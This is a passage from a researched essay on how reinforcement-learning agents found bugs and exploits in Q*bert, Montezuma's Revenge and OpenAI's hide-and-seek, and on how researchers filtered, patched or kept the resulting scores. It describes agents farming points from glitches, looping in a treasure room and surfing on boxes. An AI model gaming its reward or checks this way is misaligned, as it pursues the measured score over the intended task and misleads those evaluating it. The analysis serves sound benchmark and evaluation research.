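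Programmers call this an out-of-bounds write. The code stores a value in a list without checking that the list is long enough, and overwrites whatever comes after the list in memory.

The theory explains why Coily is missing from the blinking pyramid while his noise continues. The game makes the noise when it picks his direction, not when he moves. The theory also explains why players had seen Coily jump two spaces after Q\*bert catches the green ball, which briefly freezes the other characters by the same method. It agrees with FujiSkunk's belief, posted two years earlier, that Coily must be on the pyramid at the end of the level.

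The scoring rate also supports the explanation that a bonus never finishes counting. An episode lasted at most 100,000 frames, so the successful games earned about 10 points a frame on average, or roughly 600 a second. To earn that from cubes at 25 points each, Q\*bert would have to change 24 of them every second. The points must come from something that runs by itself, as such a bonus would.

The theory may also explain the pause, although ChildOfCv doesn't mention it. Coily's direction depends on Q\*bert's position when the count passes 7 for the second time. If Q\*bert has already hopped upwards, the game might send Coily up instead of down, which would keep Coily on the pyramid. Waiting briefly in the bottom row would prevent that. It is less obvious why Q\*bert should then be confined to the bottom two rows unless he jumps from a blue cube.

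ChildOfCv called all this "just a theory" and had not yet reproduced the bug on a system that shows the contents of memory. Nobody had replied in the discussion by September 2025, and no test of the idea seems to have appeared elsewhere. Somebody could test it without much difficulty by triggering the bug in an emulator and checking whether Coily's row becomes 7 and his horizontal position keeps appearing at $D0. They could then change his row to 6 by hand and see whether the round ends. Because Sampson had already produced the bug on a console, nobody could dismiss the result as an emulator fault.

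### The life that was never lost

In the agent's other solution, it collects some points and then stops working on the pyramid. It waits until Coily is right beside it, then jumps off the edge. Coily follows and dies, and the agent keeps repeating the cycle.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent loses a life each time but earns enough points from killing Coily to get an extra one. The BBC, Knight and Inverse's *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack* repeated this explanation, but it does not fit the rules of the port. According to Parker Brothers' manual, players earn extra lives by completing rounds, not by scoring points. They get one after the first five rounds and another after every four rounds after that. An agent that stays on the first pyramid never completes a round, so under these rules it would earn no extra lives.

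The explanation may have come from another version of the game. According to Parker Brothers' manual for a different home version, players do earn extra lives for points, one for the first 6,000 and one for every 12,000 after that. But even those rules would not keep the agent alive. Coily is worth 500 points in both versions, so the agent would need 12 kills to earn the first extra life and 24 to earn each later one. If it started with four lives and lost one per kill, it would run out of lives after earning about 2,000 points from Coily.

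Lehman and colleagues instead describe the loop as a known bug in which the game "for some reason" does not count the jump as a lost life. They don't present this as a correction, but two of the three people who ran the experiment are among their co-authors.

Players had known a nearly identical trick for some time. The Atari Compendium credits Tom E. Swingle with finding that Q\*bert can jump off the top of the pyramid to the right, with Coily close behind, without penalty. A player can use this to pass 100,000 points and roll over the score counter without leaving the first pyramid. FujiSkunk described the same trick on AtariAge and said it works every time. The agent's version differs only in that Q\*bert jumps left from a cube on the left side of the pyramid.

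The evidence clearly favours Lehman and colleagues. Their account fits the port's rules and a bug that players already knew about, while the original explanation requires a source of extra lives that this version doesn't have. The video could also have decided between the two explanations, because the game shows the remaining Q\*berts at the top of the screen. If the agent were losing lives and winning them back, that number would go down and up again.

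The loop is a glitch, because Hampton's game is supposed to take a life when Q\*bert falls and doesn't. It would be an exploit if the agent really lost a life on each jump and earned it back, since the designers intended dying, killing enemies and gaining lives to be part of the game. The BBC was wrong to report that no human player was believed to have discovered the agent's tricks.

### Is a fragile trick more likely to be a bug?

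The blinking pyramid appeared in only eight of 30 test games, but results from the same experiment suggest that such fragility is not a sign of a bug. The *Breakout* network that dug a tunnel through the bricks, a legitimate strategy, also failed from many starting positions. The standard deviation of its scores was 1.5 times the mean, compared with 1.6 times for the *Q\*bert* network. In *Pong*, where scores run from −21 to 21, one network averaged 11.2 with a standard deviation of 17.8, and nobody has suggested that it had found a bug.

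Some bugs are also reliable. Jumping off the top of the pyramid with Coily behind works every time, according to FujiSkunk, and it is as much a fault in the code as the blinking pyramid.

A comparison within one game is more informative. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report 12 sets of 30 *Q\*bert* test games, from two training methods at two stages of training. In nine sets, every game ended with the same score (a standard deviation of zero), however long the agent had idled at the start, so the unstable network stands out. But another of their networks averaged 5,137 with a standard deviation of 4,094, and they do not link that one to a bug. An unusual spread of scores is a good reason to watch the games, but it doesn't identify the cause.

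The emulator ran the same way every time, and the network always chose the action it rated highest. Only the number of idle moves at the start varied, from none to 30, so each network could play at most 31 different games. From any given start, the blinking pyramid would appear either every time or never. Eight successes in 30 therefore reflect how many starting delays allow the trick to work, rather than a 27 percent chance of success on each attempt.

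### What sticky actions can test

Sticky actions, introduced by Machado and colleagues, randomly delay inputs during play, which is a tougher test than idle moves at the start. At the default repeat chance of one in four, a change of input arrives on time with probability 3/4, exactly one frame late with probability 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, and later still with probability 1/16.

Small delays add up, making a long sequence of inputs hard to replay. The table gives the chance that a memorised sequence still works if every input must be on time and the delays are independent.

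| Inputs in the sequence | Each must be exact | Each may be one frame late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 94% |
| 5 | 24% | 72% |
| 10 | 6% | 52% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 28% |

An agent that reacts to the screen can do better than this, because it can see that a hop came late and adjust. The nine sets of identical scores show that Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested without sticky actions, since random delays would almost certainly have changed the outcome of some of those games. With sticky actions, the *Q\*bert* network would probably reach the blinking pyramid less often, but nobody appears to have tested this.

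Such a test would still not show whether the behaviour was a bug, because sticky actions change only the inputs, not the ROM or the emulator. An easy glitch, such as jumping off with Coily behind, could still work despite the delays, while a difficult but legitimate manoeuvre could fail. The test also could not distinguish a game bug from an emulator bug, because both would be tested with the same delayed inputs.

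With sticky actions during training, a glitch that needs precise timing would pay off less often, so the agents might never learn it. That is useful for a benchmark, where researchers want scores that reflect skill. But the bug would still be in the ROM, and a company using agents to look for faults would lose a chance to find it.

The repeat probability is easy to overlook because it depends on the version of the environment. Farama's documentation lists it as 25 percent for versions 0 and 5 of its Atari environments and zero for version 4. Farama encourages researchers to keep the default randomness and to report which setting they used.

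Someone tracing a bug needs sticky actions turned off, so that they can replay the moment when the bug appears as often as needed and compare the memory just before and just after it. For the blinking pyramid, ChildOfCv asked in 2020 for a saved copy of the game's state from that moment, which would have been enough to start checking the theory about $D0.

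## Filtering and patching a benchmark: Montezuma's Revenge

Sampson located the *Q\*bert* bug by trying it on his own console. Researchers who met strange scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*, another Atari 2600 game, usually faced the more pressing question of which points to include in the results they published. Between 2018 and 2026, different researchers blamed the emulator, the game and the ALE. They also handled the scores in very different ways, which makes the game a good case for comparing the options.

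### Why the game became a test of exploration

The player guides a character through a series of rooms, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding enemies and traps. Each level ends in a treasure room, where 1,000-point gems appear for a while before the game moves the player to the next level.

Agents that learn by trial and error find this very hard, because the first points are so far from the start. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, break the route to the first key into five steps: down a ladder, down a rope, down another ladder, over a skull and up a third ladder. The chance of reaching the key is the product of the chances of managing each step:

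P(key) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If random play completed each of the five steps one time in ten, it would complete all five one time in 100,000. Salimans and Chen report that random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that standard agents scored 2,500 points or fewer, even after as many as 22 billion frames, and never finished the first level.

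Researchers adopted the game as a test of exploration, meaning how well an agent finds rewards that it can't reach by chance. The methods that eventually succeeded save the emulator's state at promising moments and return there thousands of times to try something else, which is also a good way to find bugs. Because rewards are rare, any action that gives a reward repeatedly will attract an agent that has found it.

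### The key that came back

Salimans and Chen recorded a single game as a demonstration, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. The demonstration scored 71,500 points. They started their agent near the end of the recording and moved the starting point earlier whenever at least 20 percent of its attempts matched the demonstration's score from there. After about 50 billion frames, the agent could play from the beginning and scored 74,500.

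OpenAI first published the result in July 2018, in the blog post *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration*. At 4:25 in a video of the agent, a key reappears and the agent uses it to take a different route from the demonstration. The README for the code, *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*, attributes this to "a flaw in the emulator", and the same sentence appears in OpenAI's own repository. But in their paper that December, Salimans and Chen call the key's return "a feature of the game that was unknown to us", without explaining the change.

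Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, agree with the paper. They say the key in the first room returns after enough time, and that this is a feature, not a bug. Their main argument is that some levels require this key several times before the player can advance.

None of these accounts mentions a test on a console or a reading of the ROM's code, so nobody has shown that the emulator was at fault. The wrapper is an unlikely cause, since reading the score shouldn't put a key back in a room. The emulator is harder to rule out, but it has no code about keys. A fault there would have to restore one object to its proper place after a delay while the rest of the game ran normally. A timer in the ROM would explain this much more easily. If Mhammedi and Cohan are right that some levels need the key more than once, the designers must have intended it to return,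 or players would get stuck.

Somebody with the cartridge could easily check this by taking the key, waiting in the next room and going back to look.

Both teams kept the scores. The key made only a modest difference in the 2018 run, since the agent's 3,000-point lead over the demonstration came from picking up more jewels. It matters more in 2026, because some of Mhammedi and Cohan's best agents walk back and forth between the first room and a neighbouring one until the key reappears, instead of travelling to distant rooms. If the designers meant the reappearing key to rescue players who needed another one, this is an exploit, because it uses an intended mechanic to skip much of the level. It still gets the agent to the next level, so it is not a point-farming loop.

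### Scores above 800,000

In *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezuma's Revenge*, Garmulewicz, Michalewski and Miłoś (2018) trained agents partly by reinforcement learning and partly by imitating 14 recorded games. A typical agent averaged 27,052 points over 100 test games and completed the first level in 60 percent of them. But scores occasionally passed 100,000, and the highest was 804,900.

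Garmulewicz and colleagues attribute those scores to "an unreported bug in Montezuma's Revenge". In their results, they identify the bug by its very high scores and refer readers to a video, but they give no evidence that the fault is in the ROM rather than the emulator. "In Montezuma's Revenge" may mean only that the bug occurred while the agent was playing that game.

They left the affected games out of the mean, which was sensible because one such game can distort it badly. If 99 games averaged 27,052 and one scored 804,900, the overall mean would be:

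(99 × 27,052 + 804,900) / 100 ≈ 34,830

That is 29 percent higher, and it would have put their agent ahead of another method in their comparison table that averaged 29,384. But the table's column for maximum scores still includes the 804,900, alongside Salimans and Chen's 74,500, so a reader who skips the text will see an agent whose best score was almost 11 times higher.

Leaving out whole games also discards the points the agent earned properly before it triggered the bug. If the bug occurs late in a level, the omitted games are among the agent's better ones, so excluding them could make it look slightly worse than it was. It would be better to stop counting points when the bug begins, though someone would first have to identify that point in each game.

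### The treasure room curse

Go-Explore, the method of Ecoffet and colleagues, searches the game before it trains any neural network. It shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with only a few levels of brightness, and groups screens that look the same after shrinking into one "cell". For each cell, an archive holds a saved game and the inputs that led there. The program repeatedly picks a cell, restores its saved game and tries 100 random actions. If these lead to a new cell, the program adds it to the archive. If they reach a known cell with a higher score than the stored route did, the new route replaces the old one.

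Ecoffet and colleagues ran this search 100 times, for 1.2 billion frames each, and 57 runs completed the first level. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring route used a bug called the "treasure room curse". After a particular sequence of actions, the game no longer moves the player out of the treasure room. The gems keep appearing, so the agent can collect 1,000 points at a time until the episode ends.

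Random actions must have triggered the curse at first, but it became so common because of the archive's replacement rule. Once a route had triggered the curse, each further gem raised that route's score, so the program kept it over routes without the curse.

Ecoffet and colleagues call the curse a little-known bug in the game and cite the Atari Compendium, the catalogue that credits Sampson for his work on *Q\*bert*. That citation is better evidence than Garmulewicz and colleagues give for their bug. If players had already seen the curse, the ALE's wrapper can't be the cause, because people playing at home don't use it. The catalogue rules out the emulator only if at least one of those players saw the curse on a console.

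#### Removing the cursed routes

The next stage of Go-Explore trains a neural network on the best routes, using Salimans and Chen's method of starting near the end of a route and working backwards. Training on cursed routes would have taught the network to stay in the treasure room, so Ecoffet and colleagues discarded every route that ended below the highest level in that run's archive. The curse prevents the agent from leaving the treasure room, so a route that reached level 2 cannot have triggered it on level 1.

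The rule is neat because it doesn't need to recognise the curse. It wrongly discards routes that ended on an earlier level without triggering the curse, but this hardly matters when the aim is to find one good demonstration per run. More seriously, it can't remove routes that triggered the curse on the highest level reached. For example, a route that triggered the curse in the treasure room of level 2 would pass the filter if no other route in that run had reached level 3.

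Ecoffet and colleagues then trained five networks on ten demonstrations each. The networks averaged 43,763 points and completed the first level in 99.8 percent of test games. The completion rate is reassuring, because an agent stuck in the first treasure room would never complete the level. The mean of 57,439 that they report for the search itself probably still includes cursed routes, because they describe the filter as a step in choosing demonstrations.

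A second version of Go-Explore didn't need the filter. Ecoffet and colleagues gave it the character's position, room, level and keys, and made it more likely to choose cells on the highest level it had reached. It therefore spent less time in earlier treasure rooms, and none of its best routes used the curse, even though the bug was still in the game.

Mhammedi and Cohan use a simpler rule when testing their trained agents. If an agent receives 30 or more rewards of exactly 1,000 points in a row, their software discards the game. The rule catches endless loops well but short ones less well. An agent that triggered the curse and left or died after 29 gems would keep 29,000 points, more than Garmulewicz and colleagues' typical agent scored in a whole game.

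#### Is it the bug from 2018?

The agent may well have used the treasure room curse in the 804,900-point game. A score that high requires a large, repeatable source of points, and about 800 gems would be enough. Under the usual limit of 400,000 frames per game, the agent would need one gem every 500 frames, or roughly every eight seconds. That seems plausible in a room where gems keep appearing, though Garmulewicz and colleagues may have used a different limit.

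Their description of the bug as "unreported" is weak evidence against this, since researchers could easily have missed an entry on a hobbyist website. But the score alone isn't enough to identify the cause, because *Montezuma's Revenge* has at least one other bug that gives points repeatedly. A list of the agent's rewards would probably settle the question, since the curse should produce hundreds of consecutive 1,000-point rewards in the same room.

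### Past a million points

Later agents exceeded the limit of the score counter. *First return, then explore*, by the same team as *Go-Explore*, reports that the counter returns to zero at a million points and that the ALE records this as a reward of minus one million. The team patched the fault.

This is the score rollover that Toromanoff and colleagues found in *Asterix*, and a little algebra shows why it matters so much here. Each reward is the change in the score since the last frame, so if *s*₀ is the score at the start and *s*ₙ the score after *n* frames, the rewards add up to:

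(*s*₁ − *s*₀) + (*s*₂ − *s*₁) + … + (*s*ₙ − *s*ₙ₋₁) = *s*ₙ − *s*₀

The intermediate values cancel, so the agent's total is whatever the counter shows at the end, however many times it has rolled over. The best single game in Ecoffet and colleagues' 2019 work scored 18,003,200 points over 28.7 hours. An unpatched wrapper would have recorded 3,200, below the average human score of 4,753.

Comparing agents with the human record, which Ecoffet and colleagues give as 1,219,200, also requires the patch. The counter can't show a score that high, so whoever recorded it must have counted the rollover separately. Without a similar correction, no agent could appear to beat the record. With the patch, the agents in the 2021 work averaged 1,731,645 even within the usual time limit.

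This is the least controversial response because the patch changes only how the ALE interprets the ROM's score counter. The agent plays the same game and gets the points it earned.

#### The last life

The other fault the team reported occurs on the agent's last life. They say the original game doesn't have it, which would put the fault in the emulator or the ALE. To confirm this, somebody would have to create the same situation on a console and see what happened. As with *Q\*bert*, a lack of reports from console owners would not be enough.

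The team avoided the problem by ending each episode at the first death, so the agent never reached its last life. Ecoffet and colleagues had already used this rule in 2019 for an unrelated reason. They tracked which room the character was in by watching for sudden jumps across the screen, and a character who dies also jumps, back to where it entered the room.

The rule probably lowers the agent's score somewhat, since the agent gives up its spare lives. It removes little strategy, because dying in *Montezuma's Revenge* only sends the character back to somewhere it has already been. It would have changed *Pitfall!*, another game the team studied, much more. In *Pitfall!*, a dead character returns to the left side of the screen, so an agent entering from the right can die on purpose to skip the hazards in between. Ecoffet and colleagues let agents keep playing after a death there.

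### The bug in the middle room

Mhammedi and Cohan found a previously undocumented bug in 2026. It occurs on every level, in a room with a torch and a rolling skull. They show it in five frames:

1. The character hangs on a rope on the right-hand side of the room, carrying a key.
2. The character jumps to the left.
3. Over the next two frames, it approaches the platform where the skull patrols.
4. In the last frame, it touches the platform. The key disappears and the agent receives a reward.

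The agent can then return to the first room, wait for the key to reappear and repeat the process. This point-farming loop depends on both a glitch and the key's reappearance, which is probably an intended mechanic. If the key didn't reappear, the agent could collect the unintended reward only as many times as it had keys to lose.

Mhammedi and Cohan call this both a bug in *Montezuma's Revenge* and an "environment bug", a term that could cover the ROM, the emulator and the wrapper. The frames show that the character also loses its key, which would not happen if the wrapper had simply misread the score. A fault in the ROM seems most likely. Keys are meant to open doors, so the game might be treating the platform as a door, but this is a guess that would need to be checked in the code.

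The search constantly saves and restores games, which could also be the cause. If a saved copy left something out, the restored game could behave in ways that a continuous game never would. Playing the sequence from the start without restoring anything would test this, but the search keeps the saved games and throws away the inputs. Go-Explore stores the full list of inputs for each route, which a person would need to replay a discovery elsewhere.

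#### Why one bug could stop the whole search

Mhammedi and Cohan's search runs 128 copies of the game in four groups of 32. It plays mostly random actions in each copy for a short time, then picks each group's winner, the surviving copy with the most points. An estimate of how unfamiliar the screen is breaks ties. Copies that have died restart from the winner's position. At regular intervals, the program moves every copy in a group to its winner's position, and moves any group with fewer points than the overall leader to the leader's position.

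This works well when points indicate progress. But a copy that finds the middle-room bug outscores the others, so soon all 128 copies are playing from its position. The same thing happens after the next key. The search would stay on one level, gaining points without exploring further.

#### Recognising the bug by sight

Mhammedi and Cohan built a detector that runs during the search, since discarding the affected games afterwards would have let the search waste most of its time. The detector operates only when a copy of the game receives a positive reward, and it makes two checks.

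It first checks whether the character is in the middle room. It cuts a square of 20 by 20 pixels from the screen, at a place that looks different in other rooms, and compares it with stored pictures of the middle room from several levels. The measure is the ordinary Euclidean distance. If *x*ᵢ is the brightness of a pixel on the screen and *r*ᵢ the brightness of the same pixel in the stored picture, then over all 400 pixels:

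*d* = √( Σ (*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)² )

A small distance means the pictures match. The detector then finds the largest change in any pixel around the rope between consecutive frames, using the last four frames. A large change suggests that the character has just jumped off the rope.

If both checks succeed, the program treats that copy of the game as dead, even though the character is alive. The copy can no longer be the winner, and the program replaces it at the next opportunity with a copy of a game that hasn't used the bug.

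The detector will sometimes be wrong. A false alarm removes one of the 128 copies and leaves the rest running, but a missed case could draw the whole search into the loop. It therefore makes sense to set the thresholds to favor false alarms over missed cases.

The detector's main limitation is that it recognises only one bug, approached in one way. It would miss the same bug if the character could trigger it by reaching the platform from another direction, and it would not detect a new bug in another room. A person had to find and understand the bug before writing the rule, so the method can only contain bugs that are already known.

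The detector also seems to have operated only during the search. Mhammedi and Cohan say they trained their final agents on the game's original rewards, without the extra signals they used for exploration. The training demonstrations were free of the bug to the extent that the detector worked, but the agents could in principle have rediscovered it. The test for 30 consecutive gems would not detect this unless the bug also gave exactly 1,000 points.

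### How the responses affect comparisons

These decisions also determine which scores it is fair to compare.

| Response | Who used it | Comparison with other agents | Comparison with human records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave affected games out of the mean | Garmulewicz and colleagues, for the games of up to 804,900 points | Fair if other teams do the same, though the agent also loses points it earned properly | Reasonable for the mean; misleading for the maximum, which still includes the bug |
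| Filter demonstrations before training | Ecoffet and colleagues, for the treasure room curse | Fair, as long as the trained agent doesn't rediscover the bug | Fair if the record holder didn't use the curse either |
| Discard test games with 30 gems in a row | Mhammedi and Cohan, for the treasure room curse | Mostly fair, but an agent can keep up to 29,000 points from a short loop | The remaining points are few next to a record of 1.2 million |
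| Remove affected copies during the search | Mhammedi and Cohan, for the middle-room bug | Keeps the search useful, but doesn't check the final scores | No direct effect |
| Patch the reading of the score | *First return, then explore*, for score rollover | Agents tested without the patch look far worse once they pass a million | Necessary for any score above a million |
| End the episode at the first death | *First return, then explore*, for the last-life bug | Unfair to the agent if others use all their lives | Probably understates the agent, since human players can use all their lives |
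| Report the behaviour and keep the score | Salimans and Chen and Mhammedi and Cohan, for the returning key | Favours agents that have learned to wait for the key | Fair, provided that human players may wait too |

Only the patch required knowing whether the bug was in the ROM or the emulator. The other responses work equally well either way, which may be why researchers put so little effort into finding out. For example, a team can exclude the treasure room curse from its results without testing for it on a console.

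The returning key is different because its origin affects whether the points should count. People can use the key too if the ROM produced it, but if the emulator did, agents that use it are playing a slightly different game from the people whose records they are trying to beat. The description of the key changed from a flaw to a feature within a few months, with no published test in between, and the agent kept its score of 74,500 under both descriptions.

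A patch can cause new problems when it changes the game's memory rather than only how software reads it. Mhammedi and Cohan wanted to explore *Pitfall!* without its 20-minute time limit, so they reset the clock in the console's memory at every step. They found that setting it to exactly 20:00 or 0:00 had unintended side effects, so they chose 19:59. Someone who saw one of those side effects without knowing about the patch might mistake it for a bug in the game.

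A published comparison can combine several of these decisions. Mhammedi and Cohan's agents averaged 196,312 points, and their table lists 43,791 for the Go-Explore agents in *First return, then explore*. The newer agents could benefit from waiting for keys, and a test discarded their games if they stayed too long in the treasure room. Waiting probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the weakest run of Mhammedi and Cohan's agents averaged 130,501, and the paper mentions waiting only when discussing some of the best agents.

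Reporting the number of levels completed as well as the score would help here, as in *Kangaroo*. Both the treasure room curse and the middle-room bug should produce an unusually high number of points per level. An agent that scored 804,900 points on its first level, for example, would stand out. Ecoffet and colleagues give both figures for the version of Go-Explore that had access to the agent's position and level. Its trained agents averaged 666,474 points and 49.7 levels, or about 13,400 points per level. Their record game reached 18,003,200 points and 1,441 levels, or about 12,500 points per level. These similar rates suggest that the record came from completing levels and not from staying in a treasure room.

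## Repairing the engine and retraining: physics faults

Researchers who study Atari games can patch the wrapper or discard a score, but they rarely rewrite the ROM. Researchers who build their own game can also change its rules or physics, train new agents, and see whether the strange behaviour comes back. The physics engines behind many of these games tend to fail in a few recognisable ways.

### How an object gets through a wall

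A physics engine advances the world in short steps. At each step it moves every object, checks for objects that now overlap, and separates them. Faults can occur between the checks and during the separation.

Suppose a simple engine takes 60 steps a second, and a small object flies at 30 metres per second towards a wall 0.2 metres thick. The object moves 30/60 = 0.5 metres per step. If it is 0.1 metres short of the wall after one step, it is 0.2 metres beyond the far side after the next. The engine checks for overlap only at each step, so it detects no collision and the object passes through the wall.

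A slower object can also get through. At 9 metres per second it moves 0.15 metres per step, so it could start 0.02 metres in front of the wall and end 0.13 metres inside it. The far side is then closer than the near side, so an engine that pushes objects out by the shortest route will push this one out through the far side.

Separation can also add speed. To remove an overlap of 0.1 metres in a single step, the engine has to move the object at 0.1 × 60 = 6 metres per second. If the object keeps that speed and is heading upwards, it rises

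*v*² / 2*g* = 36 / 19.6 ≈ 1.8 metres

although nothing in the game threw it.

Taking shorter steps stops the fast object from skipping the wall. At 240 steps a second, it moves only 0.125 metres per step, though the game needs four times as much computing. But removing the same 0.1-metre overlap in one of these steps requires a speed of 24 metres per second, so this repair could make the launching worse unless the developer also limits the separating speed. Engines that researchers use are more sophisticated than this example, but they also work in steps and have to deal with overlaps.

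### Six rounds of hide-and-seek

The best-known study of such behaviour is *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Researchers at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics engine popular in robotics research. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents could move, grab an object, or lock it in place so that the other team couldn't move it.

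A game lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move during the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and neither team scored. After that, each hider got 1 point per step if the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers got the opposite. Nobody earned points for touching a box or a ramp.

The agents still learned to use both. The table shows the six stages. The first five come from Baker and colleagues, and the count for the last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

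| Stage | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase, hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on boxes to the fort | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box they can before building | 458 million |

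These counts are approximate. In a separate comparison of training settings, Baker and colleagues report that the agents reached stage 4 after 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training. The researchers had expected the agents to stop at that stage.

### Box surfing

OpenAI called the fifth stage box surfing. A seeker drags a box next to a locked ramp and climbs the ramp onto the box. It then grabs the box it is standing on and moves, and the box carries it to the fort.

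A person standing on a crate can't move it by pulling on it, because the pull on the crate and the pull on the person cancel out. But in this game, an agent's movement action applies a force directly to the agent, and Baker and colleagues let it work whether or not the agent was on the ground. When the agent is holding a box, the force moves both. The seeker would therefore still surf on the box even if MuJoCo calculated the physics perfectly.

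So the cause is a movement rule that OpenAI wrote for its game, and the engine is probably not at fault. Yet OpenAI's announcement, quoted in The Sociable, described the agents as using tools to "break our simulated physics". By EZScape's definitions, surfing looks more like an exploit than a glitch, since grabbing boxes and applying forces both worked as the code specified. It would be a glitch if OpenAI had meant agents to move only while standing on the ground and forgot to enforce that.

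Baker and colleagues count surfing as one of six strategies in their results, where it supports their claim that competition keeps producing new skills. But in the discussion section of the same paper, they give it as an example of agents exploiting "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", and call such behaviours "unwanted". Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected surfing to happen, "but it was exciting when it did".

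They left it in the runs they published, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned this defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time before locking everything.

If OpenAI had repaired the rule, stages 5 and 6 would almost certainly have disappeared, since the hiders would have had no surfing to defend against. The first four stages would probably have survived, but only if the repair was careful. For example, letting agents apply a force only while touching the floor would also have stopped them from climbing ramps, which would have eliminated stage 3. Baker and colleagues don't report an experiment of this kind.

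### Ramps that disappear and ramps that launch

Two other behaviours look more like faults in the engine. Synced's *Why Playing Hide-and-Seek Could Lead AI to Humanlike Intelligence* (2019) reports that hiders learned to push a ramp against the walls at a corner, where it passed through and vanished. Inverse adds that this worked at certain angles. According to OpenAI's descriptions, relayed by the technology site Packt Hub, a seeker could launch itself upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

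The invented engine above could explain both, with a ramp leaving on the wrong side of a wall in one case and an overlap turning into speed in the other. This is a guess about the mechanism, because nobody seems to have published a step-by-step trace of either. Calling both glitches is safer, since walls should stop ramps and ramps should not throw people.

OpenAI was clearer here about what it considered a fault. According to Packt Hub, it described the hiders as abusing "contact physics", the part of the simulation that handles touching objects. Yi Wu, one of the researchers, told Synced that the team watched the agents, noticed the odd behaviour, and then tried "to fix the physics". MuJoCo was closed commercial software at the time, so the team probably changed its settings, or the shapes of walls and ramps, rather than the engine's own code.

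Wu does not describe the agents before and after a particular repair, but the published games show that hiders didn't need the glitch that made ramps vanish. In stage 4, they legally keep ramps from the seekers by locking the ramps at the edge of the area. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a simpler arena where nobody could lock a ramp and agents lost points for taking an object out of the arena. There the hiders pulled the ramp into their room and blocked the doors behind it. These two versions suggest that the fault was just a convenient way to keep ramps from the seekers, though an observer who had seen only the vanishing ramps might have credited the hiders' success to the engine.

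There is less evidence about whether the team fixed launching. Seekers in the published games climb ramps in the ordinary way, so they could manage without launching, but Wu doesn't mention it specifically. Baker and colleagues still list agents "exploiting inaccuracies of the physics simulations" in their discussion, so we can't conclude that the team fixed all of them.

### Running away for good

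In rare cases, a hider also ran out of the arena with a box that blocked the seekers' view. This required no physics fault. Running away from a seeker is sensible, and it was a problem only because OpenAI wanted the game to take place inside the arena.

OpenAI changed the reward so that agents lose 10 points if they go too far outside a square of 18 metres. Baker told Synced that hiders tried to escape until the team introduced such a penalty. The penalty probably applies at every step outside, where a hider would lose 10 points and gain at most 1. Hiders can earn points on 240 − 96 = 144 steps, so one that is never seen earns 144. A single penalty would still leave it with 134, an excellent score for a hider that would otherwise get caught.

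When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and trained single hiders against single seekers, some hiders still used a box as a shield, running around with it between themselves and the seeker. The researchers call this a less sophisticated strategy, but they list running away behind a box and leaving the arena as an unwanted behaviour. The two behaviours are much the same, and the label depends on whether the hider crosses the arena's invisible boundary.

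### What a second training run can establish

A researcher who has repaired an engine should test the old agents in it before training new ones. Suppose seekers win 80 percent of games in the faulty engine, but the same agents win only 30 percent in the repaired one. They were evidently relying on the fault, or at least on the old physics. If newly trained seekers win 75 percent in the repaired engine, the fault was a shortcut to a result they could have reached without it. If they win only 30 percent, most of the original result depended on the fault. Testing only the old agents can't distinguish these cases, because agents often play badly after any change to a game, as *HackAtari* found in *Kangaroo*.

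Baker and colleagues report one comparison that comes close to this, although it concerns a rule rather than an engine fault. In a variant of their game, seekers collect food and hiders try to stop them. The team expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers still couldn't move and walled them in with boxes, which the researchers found "completely surprising". The game penalized hiders that came too close to the walls after the preparation phase, so one might suspect that the penalty contributed to this strategy.

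They tried three versions:

- With the original penalty, the hiders learned to trap the seekers after about 70 billion samples (steps of experience).
- Without any penalty, they learned it after 35 billion, and one hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers.
- With the penalty throughout the game, they needed 140 billion, and learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers with a long box.

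The trap appeared every time, so it did not depend on the penalty, but the penalty delayed it and changed how the hiders carried it out. If the team had trained all three versions for only 50 billion samples, the trap would have appeared in one of them, and the penalty would have seemed to determine whether it appeared at all.

The same danger applies to anyone who repairs a fault and reports that a behaviour has gone, because surfing can disappear for reasons unrelated to the rule that allows it. Surfing took 380 million games to appear in the main experiment, so a repaired version that stopped after 200 million would show no surfing whether or not the repair worked. Training settings matter too, since runs with small batches (the amount of experience used for each network update) never reached stage 4. Removing the walls and leaving everything else random cut the six stages to four, even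 though the movement rule was unchanged.

The remedy is to run the original and repaired versions several times each, for the same length of time, and compare the results. According to Synced, reaching the final stage took three to four days on 16 GPUs and 4,000 CPUs. Three runs of each version would occupy that hardware for about three weeks, which may be why so few researchers publish such comparisons.

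Whether surfing should have been repaired depends on what the experiment is meant to show, so even a flawless comparison can't decide it. Baker and colleagues claim that each team's discoveries put new pressure on the other, and surfing is good evidence for this because the hiders had to find an answer to it. They also claim that competition in a physical setting leads to skills relevant to humans. Surfing is poor evidence for that, since no human can move a crate by standing on it and willing it forwards. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers saw the unexpected behaviours as proof of discovery "in a setting with real-world rules", and surfing seems a particularly bad example of that. A researcher studying arms races could leave the movement rule in and report it, but one training a robot to stack boxes would have to repair it.

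### Sonic and the wall

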